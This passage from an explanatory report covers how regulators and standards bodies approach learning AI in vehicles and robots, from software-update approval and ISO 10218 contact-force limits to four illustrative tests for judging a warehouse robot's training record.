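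Simulators used as evidence must meet credibility criteria, which is sensible because one of the *REAP* policies parked well in simulation but never on the real car.

The comparison with a competent and careful driver is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, but vaguer, because nobody publishes a crash rate for careful drivers. Draft guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it defines and applies the concept.

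SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, has proposed guidance on collisions during real-world testing before approval, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of each collision. If the automated system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the cause. Collisions would not automatically disqualify the vehicle, however many there were. The full guidance document could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

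Such a correction is harder to demonstrate for a learned policy than for conventional software, where a programmer can point to the line that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Engineers can retrain a neural network and show that it now handles the same scene, but it may still fail in a slightly different one. In October 2026, Japan warned that when a single network does the whole driving task, its decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, which complicates accident investigations.

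### Software that changes after approval

Regulators have discussed vehicles that keep learning on the road for several years, and have mostly opposed them. Krid (2021), presenting the position of the international motoring federation FIA, listed self-learning functions in operation as "not allowed". At a UN meeting the following year, the carmakers' representative agreed that a new version of AI software that affects a vehicle's approval should need approval before deployment. The session report in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also records an International Telecommunication Union expert's view that developers would have to freeze and test such software first. UNECE's non-binding guidance, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommended that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification.

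Approving each version is practical when a company retrains its policy centrally and releases it every few weeks. It would be impossible for a policy that learned continuously. The air hockey arm updated its policy after every episode and produced about 3,000 versions in 24 hours, so a car that learned at that rate would need an approval about every 29 seconds.

One option is to approve the process that produces the updates. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would cover a company's data, training, testing, change control and monitoring, so that updated models would not each need a new approval. This could make frequent updates practical, but an authority would have to trust a process that can still release a bad version. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, introduced the school-bus fault even though the company had acceptance criteria for new releases.

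The UN group's programme for its next phase includes system updates, end-to-end AI and an item called "software parameter adaptation". Its deadline for draft amendments is January 2029. A separate UN draft, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that existing provisions may need evaluation to address how AI is tested and updated. In the United States, no federal authority has to approve a driving policy before a company installs it, so the main federal check on an update comes afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

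### Technical standards for automated vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is also built around a safety case. It specifies what the developer's argument should address but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a pass mark for performance. A developer could use it to organise evidence about training, but it sets no limit on constraint violations.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in a vehicle's AI. It applies only to systems in series-production vehicles, so it would not cover a research vehicle learning on a campus road, though it might later cover the finished policy in a production car. The UN's AI group included both standards in a reading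 list, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

### Contact between robots and workers

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that part 1 is for manufacturers and part 2 is for the companies that install robots. The new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. Part 2 covers stages from design and commissioning through operation and maintenance to disposal, but does not list learning as a separate stage (ISO, 2025). A robot that practises after installation would presumably count as being in operation, so the people around it should have the same protection as those around any other robot.

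For robots that work without fences, the standard limits the force and pressure of any contact with a person. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps part of the body against something and the person cannot move away, from transient contact, in which the robot pushes a person who can move away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces. ISO/TS 15066 allowed up to 140 newtons on a clamped hand and 280 newtons on a hand in transient contact.

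A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit. Suppose a robot of effective mass $m$ hits a body part that compresses like a spring of stiffness $k$. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all the kinetic energy, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = v\sqrt{mk}.$$

With an invented mass of 4 kg and stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 79 newtons at 0.25 metres a second and 316 newtons at 1 metre a second. To stay below 280 newtons, the robot must move no faster than about 0.88 metres a second. Clamping requires a separate limit on how hard the motors can press, because even a slow robot can crush a trapped hand.

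These limits can apply to a robot whose behaviour is still changing, because a controller outside the learner can cap speed and force from the first step of training, whatever action the policy selects. Other parts of a safety assessment may be harder to apply to a learning robot. An assessor can study the path that a conventional robot will repeat all day, but has to assume that an exploring robot will go anywhere its limits permit. According to IDEC, which sells safety equipment, the 2025 edition includes a clause on assessing contact between the robot's moving parts and its operators, and it sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. Training does not change a robot's mass, maximum force or maximum speed unless someone also changes the hardware or its controller.

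The force limits apply to each contact, so by themselves they don't restrict how many contacts below the limit a robot can make. They also protect only workers. Part 2 excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025), and part 1 excludes consumer products (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Neither part would cover a household robot that kept learning in its owner's kitchen.

Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safer, but a two-legged humanoid robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. In 2025, ISO was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

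### Four tests of an acceptable training record

Without an official limit, anyone who has to accept or reject a training record needs their own test. Suppose a warehouse robot made 12 light contacts with shelves and none with people during 40 hours of training. The table applies four possible tests to this record. The budget and the comparison with human drivers are invented.

| Test | Verdict | What would change it |
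|---|---|---|
| No violations | Fail | Counting only contact with people |
| No more than 20 contacts in the run | Pass | A budget below 12 |
| No more harm than trucks with human drivers | Pass on the cost of damage, fail on the number of contacts | A different measure of harm |
| Risk reduced as far as reasonable | Undecided | Knowing what precautions the team took |

Whether the robot meets a standard of no violations depends on what counts as a violation. If the constraint forbids any contact, the robot fails, because it made 12 contacts. If it forbids only contact with people, where the argument for allowing no violations is strongest, the robot passes, but its record is weak evidence that people are safe. At the 95% confidence level, 40 hours without touching a person is consistent with an average of one contact every 13 hours. If people were nearby for only four of those hours, the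 record is consistent with one contact for every 80 minutes that people are nearby.

The robot averaged 0.3 contacts an hour, within the set budget of 0.5. With only 12 events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.52 an hour, so another robot with the same software might exceed the budget. The result also depends on whether the budget counts contacts per hour or the share of steps spent in violation. At ten decisions a second, 40 hours contain 1.44 million steps. If each contact lasted half a second, the robot spent 60 steps in violation, a cost rate about 600 times lower than Safety Gym allows. A manager who chose the budget after seeing the record could therefore make the robot pass or fail.

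One test requires the robot to do **no more harm than the existing system**. Suppose that human-driven trucks hit a shelf once every ten hours and do $50 of damage each time, while the robot's light contacts cost $5 each. Over 40 hours, the trucks would make four contacts and do $200 of damage, while the robot made 12 contacts and did $60 of damage. Because the test is about harm, the cost of damage is a better measure for shelves than the number of contacts, but it leaves out injuries. If the trucks injured someone once every 20,000 hours, the robot would need about 60,000 hours without an injury, or 1,500 training runs of 40 hours, to show that it was safer.

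ITF calls the equivalent standard for vehicles a "positive risk balance", which means a computer driver should be no less safe than a human one. It warns that simple comparisons can hide changes in who bears the risk. In the warehouse, the owner would save money on shelves while the workers bore any new risk of injury.

**Risk reduced as far as reasonable.** British health and safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it. Suppose $300 of padding would have prevented all 12 contacts. It would have saved $60, so it was not worth buying just to protect the shelves. But the contacts may mean that the robot misjudges distances and could also hit a worker. Slowing it down and keeping people out of its aisles for the first ten hours would reduce that risk at little cost. If the team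 had already done this and trained the policy in simulation beforehand, the record might well pass. A robot that trained at full speed among workers should fail this test even if it touched nothing, although it would pass the other three.

The tests can also apply to different kinds of harm. ITF favours the Safe System approach to road safety, which assumes that mistakes will happen and aims to prevent them from causing death or serious injury. In the warehouse, the team could set a budget for shelf contacts and also limit the robot's speed and force so that the same mistake would not seriously injure a person. If the robot recorded its speed at each of the 12 contacts so far, the team could check those speeds against the limit.
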